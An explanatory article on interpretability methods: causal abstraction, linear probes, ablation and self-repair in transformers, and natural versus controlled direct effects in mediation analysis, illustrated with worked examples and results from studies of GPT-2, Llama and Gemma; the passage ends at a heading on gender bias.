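# Causal abstraction and mediation analysis as standards for representations that predict a model's behavior

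## What would it take for a model's internals to predict its behavior?

Causal abstraction and causal mediation analysis are methods for testing claims about what happens inside a neural network. Both use interventions, in which a researcher changes some of the network's intermediate values, lets the rest of the computation run, and observes the output. Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen internal component. Causal abstraction tests whether the network responds to such changes as a small, explicit algorithm would. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations.

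The claims under test usually have the form "this pattern inside the model represents X", where X might be the subject of a sentence or the decision to refuse a request. Such a claim would be most useful if it helped predict the model's behavior. Developers can try a language model on only a tiny share of the prompts that users will send, and researchers at Stanford AI Lab point out that ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how a model handles inputs unlike those in the test. An internal measurement that predicted failures on unfamiliar prompts would help developers catch problems that testing misses.

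### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The intermediate numbers in this computation are the model's activations. They depend on the input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research uses. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then reads it, computes an update and adds the update back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe one layer in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

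h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step consists of several attention heads running in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. Because every component only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer equals the initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components, and a researcher can split it into contributions from particular heads. These contributions are not independent, because each head's output depends on the outputs of earlier ones.

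A single entry of these vectors, often called a neuron, will often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. Suppose an activation has only two entries, (3, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the activation that lies along the direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If that number rises and falls with some property of the text, the direction may encode the property. A researcher can also overwrite the 2.6 without changing the rest of the vector. Setting it to zero turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08). A subspace extends this idea to several directions at once. Ten independent directions give a ten-dimensional subspace, with ten numbers to read or replace. Researchers disagree about how often networks store concepts in this linear way. Barez and colleagues treat linearity as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

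### The network as a causal model

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. A trained network fits this definition, with activations as the variables and the arithmetic specified by the weights as the mechanisms. To intervene, a researcher fixes some activations at chosen values and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

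A researcher can run a neural network twice on the same input and change a single number inside it the second time. Few other sciences allow this kind of control. A doctor testing whether a drug works by lowering blood pressure cannot set a patient's blood pressure to an exact figure while holding the rest of the body still, or observe the same patient on the same day both with and without the drug. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies on this point, writing that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's small-scale variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

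Anyone with a model's weights has a complete causal account of its computation, down to individual multiplications, but that account is little help with almost any question a user or regulator would ask. An explanation requires a shorter description, in terms such as "subject" or "refusal", and some assurance that the description is true of the network. Interventions can provide that assurance, but researchers still have to propose the description and choose which activations to change and what to change them to. Most of the difficulties with these methods come from those choices.

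### The indirect object task

Many experiments in this field use a small task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana", the indirect object of the second sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, partly because a three-step algorithm solves it: list the names so far, remove any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. They traced most of GPT-2 small's performance on the task to 26 attention heads.

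The mango sentence comes from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which tests a different algorithm for the same task. This one has a single intermediate variable, the order of the names. If the names run A, B, A, the answer is B; if they run A, B, B, as in the mango sentence, the answer is A. Both algorithms give the right answer on every sentence of this kind, so correct answers cannot show which of the two a network carries out, or whether it carries out either.

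A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how its answers are scored. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, though the right name's probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name, and the model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Larger models are not reliably more accurate. In Mueller, Geiger and colleagues' benchmark *MIB* (2025), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 99% and a Llama model with eight billion scored 71%. These errors are useful for studying forecasting, because testing a predictor of failure requires a model that sometimes fails.

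### Four claims about one pattern

Suppose a researcher reports that a certain layer "represents" the order of the names. The report could mean any of four things.

It could mean that an observer can decode the order from the layer's activations. Researchers test this with a linear probe, a linear function trained to predict the order from the activations and then evaluated on held-out sentences. If the probe does well, the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it.

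A second reading is that the activations affect the output. Observation alone can't settle this, so the researcher has to intervene. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average. Activation patching instead inserts the value that the component takes on some other input. Mueller and colleagues note an argument for patching, which is that the component only holds values it would really produce. If the answer changes, something in those activations matters. It might be the order of the names, but it might equally be the names themselves or some grammatical information that the model needs to process the sentence at all.

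The claim that the activations play the specific role of the order variable is much stronger. To test it, the researcher needs an algorithm, written down beforehand, that gives a definite answer for each swap. For example, in a second sentence, "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a drink to", the names run A, B, A and the answer is "John". If the algorithm processes the mango sentence with the order variable taken from the store sentence, it returns the second name in the mango sentence, "Kristi". That is the wrong answer to the mango sentence, and the name does not occur in the store sentence, so a patch that simply carried "John" across would not produce it. A damaged network might still output "Kristi" by luck, so the evidence has to be agreement between the network and the algorithm over many pairs of sentences, including both swaps that should change the answer and swaps that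 should not.

Finally, the report could mean that measuring the activations forecasts what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. To test this, researchers fix the measure, collect new inputs, compute the measure on each, and compare the forecasts with what the model does. Because the test involves no intervention, a measure can pass it even if what it measures has no causal effect on the model's behavior.

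Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many rarely active features, to look for signs of failure in GPT-2 small. The feature most strongly linked to failure was on average 56 times more active on failed prompts than on successful ones. It responded to the word "keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which one person hands "the keys" to another. But when the researchers removed the feature's contribution on those prompts, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. At that layer, the feature was a good sign of failure but was not enough to explain it.

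*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims like these by Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, whose rungs, from bottom to top, are association, intervention and counterfactuals. It argues that researchers often describe evidence of association in the language of the higher rungs. For example, a successful probe for refusal shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but they report that the layer causes refusal. Decoding belongs on the bottom rung and an effect on the output belongs on the middle one. The role claim belongs on the top rung, because it concerns what the model would have answered to the same sentence if one variable had been different. The ladder has no separate rung for forecasting. The field's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a "feature" as a structure whose activation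 is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, which takes two separate kinds of evidence to establish.

### Scoring a forecast when the inputs change

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build a measure and the inputs it is later applied to. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, define it relative to the task because researchers often cannot see a model's training data. Under their definition, the details of a problem vary but the correct way to solve it stays the same. On a version of the indirect object task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98% of the original prompts correctly. Its accuracy fell to 83% when the names of ancient Chinese poets replaced common American ones, and to 71% when the prompt was reworded. Huang and colleagues deliberately picked changes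 that hurt the model. This is reasonable because a warning is useful in those conditions, but it means their shifts are not a random sample of what a deployed model would meet.

The usual score for such forecasts is the AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a measure rates a model's confidence on five prompts. The ratings are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 on the three that the model answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 on the two it gets wrong. The right answer has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the ratings on five new prompts are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for right answers and 0.7 and 0.4 for wrong ones, the right answer has the higher rating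 in only three of the six pairs, and the AUC-ROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

AUC-ROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, so it requires no cut-off between "will succeed" and "will fail", and it isn't inflated when the model is nearly always right. It does depend on which prompts are included. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, the phrase "the keys" occurs in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. A detector that outputs 1 if a prompt contains the phrase and 0 if it does not would therefore have an AUC-ROC of 0.84 for predicting failure. Their linear probe on the whole residual stream reached 0.929 on the same prompts. If the prompts containing "the keys" were removed, the detector would give every remaining prompt the same score and its AUC-ROC would drop to 0.5, although the model still fails on 19 of those 255 prompts.

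### Do stricter causal tests make for better forecasts?

The argument for expecting this starts from failures like the detector's. A variable that only correlates with success or failure is useful only while the correlation lasts, and a change of inputs can end it. Huang and colleagues reason that a variable the model actually uses to reach its answers should predict more reliably when inputs change. As long as the model solves the task in the same way, that variable must have the right value for the answer to be right, whatever names or wording the input contains.

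A variable inside a model can pass a causal test and still fail to predict the model's behavior, for at least two reasons. The model might use one mechanism on the inputs where researchers ran the test and a different one elsewhere, in which case the result does not carry over. Or it might compute the variable correctly every time and make its mistakes at a later step, so that the variable passes a strict test but carries no information about which answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues tested prediction directly on five tasks, with results that mostly favor the causal measures, but they predicted only whether an answer would be correct. Warning of deception, for example, would require predicting a different kind of behavior, for which there may be no agreed algorithm to test against.

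## Why are a probe and a single ablation weak evidence?

A linear probe needs only stored activations and labels, and an ablation needs only one extra run of the model, so many claims about representations begin with one or the other. Both can mislead even when done correctly. A probe can put most of its weight on directions that the network ignores, and an ablation can leave the output almost unchanged even though the component was responsible for that output in the intact model.

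### How a probe gets its weights

Suppose a researcher wants to read a number f, such as a person's year of birth, off a model's activations. The simplest probe uses ordinary least squares. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the products, with weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over the training examples. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) worked out which directions get large weights.

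Their derivation describes the activations by their principal components, perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. If the activations and the target both have mean zero, the total squared error splits into a separate problem for each direction. Write z_j for example j's coordinate along one direction, f_j for its target and w for the weight. The part of the error that depends on w is

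Σ (w z_j − f_j)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ z_j f_j / Σ z_j² = (covariance of z and f) / (variance of z)

Dividing by the variance can give a large weight to a direction along which the activations barely vary, even if that direction has no real relation to the target. For such an unrelated direction, the sample covariance with the target over n independent examples is typically about σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a weight of about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

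For example, suppose a probe is trained on 8,000 examples and its target has a standard deviation of 1. Direction A has a standard deviation of 2 and a real covariance of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5/4, or 0.125. Direction B has a standard deviation of 0.01 and is unrelated to the target. Chance gives it a covariance of about 0.00011, and dividing by its variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, nine times that of A. This barely changes the probe's readings, because B's coordinate is so small that it adds only about 0.01 to them. But the weight vector points almost entirely along B, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the direction in which the model stores the target.

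Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, and the formula becomes covariance / (variance + λ/n). With λ at 10,000, the added term is 1.25. A's weight falls a little, to 0.095, while B's falls to about 0.00009.

### A probe that reads birth years and cannot change them

Emneby and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama-2-7B. They fitted probes on 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999, using the activation at the last token of the name. Each prompt ended with "was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. To test a direction, they took a base prompt about one person and replaced the activation's coordinate along that direction with its value from a source prompt about someone else. If the model uses the direction for birth year, the predicted decade should move to the source person's. The intervention loss is the average squared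 distance, in decades, between the prediction after the swap and the source person's decade. For comparison, they also tested a direction from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains on the results of such swaps.

| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle from the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
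| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probe read birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. One reason, as the variance column shows, is that activations differ so little along this direction that a swap hardly changes them. A mixture of directions that do nothing individually might still have an effect, so Emneby and colleagues also let DAS search among the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights. It found no direction that changed the answer.

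Even the better directions give only partial control. The typical error, taken as the square root of the loss, was 3.7 decades for least squares, 2.7 for ridge and 2.5 for DAS. Emneby and colleagues also helped the ridge probe by trying a range of penalties and keeping the one with the lowest intervention loss. Higher penalties made the swaps less effective again.

On Llama, an ordinary check on held-out data would have exposed the problem. With a fifth of the prompts set aside, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training prompts to 0.38 on the others, while the ridge probe's barely changed. This check can fail, as it did in the second test case, a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. To predict well, the transformer has to track how probable each state is given the symbols so far, and researchers can calculate those probabilities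 exactly. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe read them with less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error, yet changing the activations along its directions still had almost no effect on the transformer's predictions. In the main experiment, which used every sequence of up to eight symbols, the intervention loss was 0.214 for least squares and 0.002 for ridge. Sampling noise cannot explain that gap, since the dataset includes every sequence, and Emneby and colleagues do not claim to know where the covariance comes from. Whatever its source, least squares inflates the covariance by dividing it by a very small variance, and a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 91% of the probe's squared weight.

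So a probe can fail the causal test and still be more accurate on new inputs of the same kind. Its weakness would appear if the kind of input changed. In the worked example, a new set of prompts that shifted direction B by 0.5 would shift the probe's reading by more than half a standard deviation, but the behavior of a model that does not use B would not change.

### When the probe's direction does affect the model

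The derivation covers probes for continuous quantities, but most probes used in practice sort activations into classes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. Removing the probe's whole direction changed the model's True/False answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction has an effect. To find which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features.

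They ranked the features twice, by how closely each one aligns with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The top 100 of the two lists shared only 12 features. Over five resamplings of the data, removing 23 features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 5.9%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's reading showed the opposite pattern. In the main experiment, it changed by 24% when the probe-only features were removed and by 5% when the shared ones were.

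The difference is one of degree, since the probe-only features still changed answers about six times as often as random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The main fault was ranking features by their alignment with the probe's weights, which ignores how strongly each feature activates. A feature that is always off contributes nothing, however well it aligns. When they chose 16 features by both alignment and activation, removing those features changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. The probe had detected something the model uses, but its weights alone did not show which features mattered.

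Probes can also reach high accuracy with different weights. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to the same activations with penalties of different strengths. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every strength, but the 30 most heavily weighted features under the strongest penalty had only about four in common with the 30 under no penalty.

### Redundant parts and constant parts

An ablation changes the model, so it can reveal an effect that a probe cannot. But the size of that effect can be a badly wrong measure of what the component does, as two very small networks show.

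Suppose the output is y = max(h₁, h₂) and both components equal 1 on some input, so y is 1. Setting either component to zero leaves y at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0. A researcher who tests one component at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the entire output. On another input, where h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, removing h₁ alone takes y from 1 to 0.

If the network computes the minimum instead, removing one component at a time overstates their combined effect. Removing either one takes y from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2, although the output was only 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a partial remedy, starting from a run where both components have the wrong value and restoring them one at a time. Restoring either one recovers the output if the network computes the maximum, but does nothing if it computes the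 minimum. Researchers seldom know beforehand how a network combines two components, so they need both the removal and the restoration experiments.

The second network has a component b that outputs 10 for every input. Another component, x, varies between 1 and 3, and the next layer computes y = max(0, x + b − 10). With b intact, y equals x. With b set to zero, y is max(0, x − 10), which is 0 for every input. The ablation breaks the network even though b carries no information about the input, and a probe on b would correctly find none.

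### What to put in the component's place

Zero ablation, the method in these examples, treats an output of zero as the absence of a component. In their study of the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later layers may depend on a component's average output as a fixed offset, as the next layer depends on b. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Applied to b, mean ablation correctly shows no effect.

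The choice of reference inputs determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name a head was passing on and that one name occurred twice, but kept the information that the head was passing on a name. If they had averaged over the task's own sentences, the ablation would also have kept the information that a name was repeated, because all of those sentences repeat one.

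A component's mean output can also be a value that it never takes. If a head outputs −1 for one name and +1 for the other, its mean is 0, and the later layers may never have received a 0 from it in training. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports this as an argument against using either zeros or means. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching that uses the component's value on a randomly drawn input, avoids this problem but inserts information about the wrong input. A head that was passing on "Mary" may now pass on "John", making the model do worse than it would with no name.

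Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second kind of damage spoofing and the loss of the original information deletion. To separate the two, they search for the single constant that does the least harm when it replaces the component on every input. Any constant deletes all the component's information about the input, so if another method does more harm, the excess must come from spoofing. This also applies to resampling, because its average harm is an average over many constants and so can't be lower than the best constant's. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero ablation for the median component, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the harm from the usual ablations came from spoofing.

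*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a related point using pairs of statements, one true and one false. Suppose a neuron takes the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Their midpoint, 2, doesn't indicate which statement the model is reading. On a scale where the true statement's value is +1, the midpoint is 0 and the false statement's value is −1, setting the neuron to zero puts it at −2. A researcher who meant to remove the signal has instead given the model an exaggerated signal of falsehood. For a pair with values of 3 and 2.8, the same rescaling puts zero at −29. Zero ablation therefore applies a different, unchosen dose to each pair.

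### Self-repair

Large language models contain the kind of redundancy that makes max(h₁, h₂) hard to study. Wang and colleagues found it by accident in GPT-2 small, where three heads, which they called name mover heads, copy the right name to the output. To check for others they had missed, they knocked out all three. The difference in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) between the right name and the other name fell by only 5%, because eight other heads, now called backup name mover heads, copied the name instead.

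They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled that out as a general explanation by finding similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network on factual prompts, later layers offset roughly 70% of the drop in the top answer's logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer contributing more, and the rest from MLP layers that normally push the top answer down pushing less.

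Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly across tokens, sometimes overcompensating for the removed head. Perhaps 30% of it occurred without any other component changing its output, because a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions slightly larger.

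Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing all three name mover heads lowered the gap between the names from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

They also proved that some backups are undetectable by any test on the intact model. If a head outputs nothing as long as the name movers work, its activation, the effect of ablating it and the output's sensitivity to it can all match those of a head that never does anything, so no score built from these quantities can distinguish the two. The real backups were nearly this hard to find. Ranking GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one identified the eight backups with an AUC-ROC of only 0.60. Ranking them by how much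 that effect grew after the name movers were removed raised the AUC-ROC to 0.94, but this method requires the researcher to know already which heads to remove first.

It is less clear whether backups really switch on. Ahmad and colleagues adjusted the key neurons for true/false judgments in four models by small steps, and found that the contributions of later components mostly changed linearly, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Of 81 components, 52 reliably pushed harder toward the right answer as the key neurons' signal weakened. On this view, the key neurons and these components always work against each other, and an ablation only removes one side. For example, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 small after the name movers are removed to two heads that lower the score of whichever name the model is about to output. The two views are closer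 than they sound, since Gong and colleagues' backups already contributed 0.57 logits before any ablation. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as interactions, where one component's effect depends on the state of others.

How much of an ablation's damage a model repairs seems to depend on its size, at least on this task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits from models in the Pythia family, which share their training data. The model with 410 million parameters recovered all of it and ended up slightly better than before, while the one with 12 billion lost 0.38 logits. The same small drop after an ablation could therefore mean that a head is unimportant in the larger model but important in the smaller one. The larger model still had backups, though.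 In a second experiment with about 0.85 logits of damage, holding selected backup heads at their normal output increased its drop from 0.58 to 0.88 logits.

Repair also occurs when components are degraded rather than removed. When Gupta and colleagues coarsely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

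### What an ablation does license

A single ablation can miss a component's role even without self-repair, if many components each contribute a little. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images when the picture conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, but on 85.5% of those examples, removing any one of them alone did not. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a backup after removing the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things, by repeating the search that had found the circuit. It found no strong, compact replacement, though the search could have missed a more diffuse one.

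Because redundancy varies this much between models and tasks, an ablation that changes nothing shows only that the rest of the network can produce the same output without the component. The component may still have been producing that output before the ablation. The name mover heads were producing it, yet removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

An ablation that changes the output supports only the claim that the component is necessary on those inputs, with the other components intact, and relative to that replacement value. Changing any of these conditions can change the result. In the max network, h₁ is necessary when h₂ is 0 but not when h₂ is 1, and the constant component b is necessary if the replacement is zero but not if it is the mean.

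The claim also leaves out what the component represents. Zeroing b and zeroing the component that carries x both reduce the output to 0, although only the second carries information about the input. Patching in values from another input distinguishes them, because patching x changes the output to the answer for that input, while patching b changes nothing.

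## What do natural and controlled direct effects measure in a neural network?

Mediation analysis changes the input, for example by swapping a name or pronoun, and divides the effect on the output into the part that passes through a chosen component, the mediator, and the part that bypasses it. An ablation instead keeps the input fixed and compares the model with and without a component. Mediation analysis comes from statistics. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces it to the linear equation models that Wright published in 1921, and credits Baron and Kenny with popularizing it in 1986 as a form of linear regression.

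In the linear model y = x + 2m, where the mediator m equals x, raising x from 0 to 1 adds 1 to y directly and 2 through m, for a total change of 3. In a nonlinear model, the direct part can depend on the mediator's value while x changes. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) give definitions that cover this case.

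### The definitions and a worked example

Y(x, m) is the output when the input is x and the mediator has the value m, and M(x) is the value the mediator takes on input x without intervention. The model's ordinary output on x is Y(x, M(x)).

As an example, take a network that computes y = x + 2m + 3xm, again with m = x. The last term is zero unless x and m are both nonzero. There are four combinations of 0 and 1, with outputs Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 2 and Y(1, 1) = 6. When x goes from 0 to 1, the effects are:

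| Effect | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Controlled direct effect (CDE), m held at 0 | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Controlled direct effect (CDE), m held at 1 | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 6 − 2 = 4 |

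For the natural direct effect, the input changes but the mediator keeps the value it had on the original input. For the natural indirect effect, the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had on the new input. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher holds the mediator at one chosen value for both inputs.

The NDE and the NIE add up to 3, which is only half of the total effect. The other half is the interaction, the part that arises only when the input and the mediator change together:

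Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)) = 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3

The total indirect effect includes the interaction of 3, so it is 2 + 3 = 5, and adding the NDE of 1 gives the full 6. A researcher could instead count the interaction as direct, which gives a total direct effect of 1 + 3 = 4, and adding the NIE of 2 again gives 6. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either division. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) credits both to Robins and Greenland.

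Sometimes the total effect comes entirely from the interaction between treatment and mediator. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin does nothing by itself, this patient's recovery is y = xm, where x is the drug and m is the aspirin. The total effect of treatment is 1, but the NDE and the NIE are both 0 because neither the drug nor the aspirin helps alone.

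The interaction can also be negative. Suppose a change of input raises both h₁ and h₂ from 0 to 1 in the max(h₁, h₂) network. With either one as the mediator, the NDE, the NIE and the total effect are all 1, so the interaction is −1.

In a network, "direct" only means "not through this mediator". If the mediator is one attention head, the direct effect includes everything the input change does through the other heads and the MLP layers. If the mediator is a set of activations that the change cannot bypass, the natural direct effect is zero by construction.

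### Patching into the clean run and the corrupted run

Two ordinary runs and two patched runs are enough to compute every effect in the table. The researcher first runs the model on each input and stores the mediator's value. The researcher then uses activation patching to rerun each input with the mediator's value from the other input. Computing a CDE at any other value of the mediator takes two more runs, one on each input.

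Researchers often call the input that produces the behavior under study "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish two ways of patching between them. Denoising puts the clean value of a component into the corrupted run, and noising puts the corrupted value into the clean run. If x = 1 is the clean input in the example, denoising raises the output from 0 to 2, so the NIE is 2. Noising lowers the output from 6 to 1, so the total indirect effect is 5.

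The two results differ because the rest of the network is in a different state in each run. In the corrupted run x is 0, so the interaction term 3xm is zero whatever the value of m, and raising m from 0 to 1 adds only 2. In the clean run x is 1, so the same change adds 2 + 3 = 5. Denoising measures the effect a component can have by itself, while noising measures the effect lost when only that component is corrupted. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, noising is the default in current research, so most published component scores include the interaction.

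The name of the effect also depends on which input counts as the starting point. Some researchers treat the clean input as the original and the corruption as the change, so x goes from 1 to 0. Patching the corrupted value into the clean run then gives the NIE of that change, which is −5. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change equals its NDE minus the NIE of the reverse change, which here is 1 − (−5) = 6. A reader needs to know which input the model was processing and where the patched value came from, because the phrase "indirect effect" doesn't specify either.

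### One name for two quantities

In 1992, Robins and Greenland called the NDE the "pure direct effect". Pearl kept their definition but changed "pure" to "natural" (Robins and Richardson 2010, *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*). Some statisticians combine the two vocabularies. For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses the unambiguous names "pure natural indirect effect" for Pearl's NIE and "total natural indirect effect" for the version that includes the interaction.

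Papers use "NIE" for two different quantities. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it for the total indirect effect and call Pearl's NIE the "pure indirect effect". Their footnote says they follow a 2013 paper by VanderWeele because that usage fits noising, the more common procedure. In the worked example, their NIE is 5 and Pearl's is 2. From here on, "NIE" means Pearl's quantity, and "total indirect effect" means the one that includes the interaction.

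Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, also use "NIE" for the total indirect effect, but for a different reason. They wanted the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total effect, and considered it a shortcoming that Pearl's pair is guaranteed to do so only in linear models. Their own pair always adds up, because Y(1, M(0)) is added in one effect and subtracted in the other. However, their indirect effect still includes the interaction, so a reader can no longer see how large the interaction is.

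### Why natural effects are easier to measure in networks than in people

The NDE depends on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment with the mediator at the value it would have had without treatment. In Pearl's drug example, each treated patient would take exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated. To learn that amount, the researcher has to leave the patient untreated, and can then no longer treat the same patient from the same starting point. Robins and Richardson describe an experiment that would solve this, in which the researcher withholds the treatment, records the mediator, returns each person to their earlier state, and then gives the treatment with the mediator fixed at the recorded value. They add that returning people to their earlier state is usually impossible, for instance when the outcome is death.

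Robins and Greenland showed that if the treatment and the mediator interact, a trial cannot separate direct from indirect effects even when it randomizes both. Pearl derived a formula for estimating the average natural direct effect from ordinary data, but it requires an assumption about how outcomes under one treatment relate to mediator values under the other. Robins and Richardson point out that no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could refute that assumption. Controlled direct effects do not require it, because a trial can assign both the treatment and a fixed value of the mediator. Partly for this reason, Naimi and colleagues (2014) suggest that controlled direct effects may serve public health questions better.

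None of this is an obstacle in a neural network, because researchers can return it to its earlier state. They can record M(0), start again with the other input and insert the recorded value, which is the experiment that Robins and Richardson describe. For a given pair of inputs, they can then calculate the NDE by subtraction, without statistical assumptions. Uncertainty returns only when they use an average over a sample of prompts to draw conclusions about other prompts.

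Y(1, M(0)) is easy to compute, but it combines a mediator value from one input with activations from another. The model might never produce that combination on real text, even though the direct effect it defines is called "natural".

### Gender bias in GPT-2

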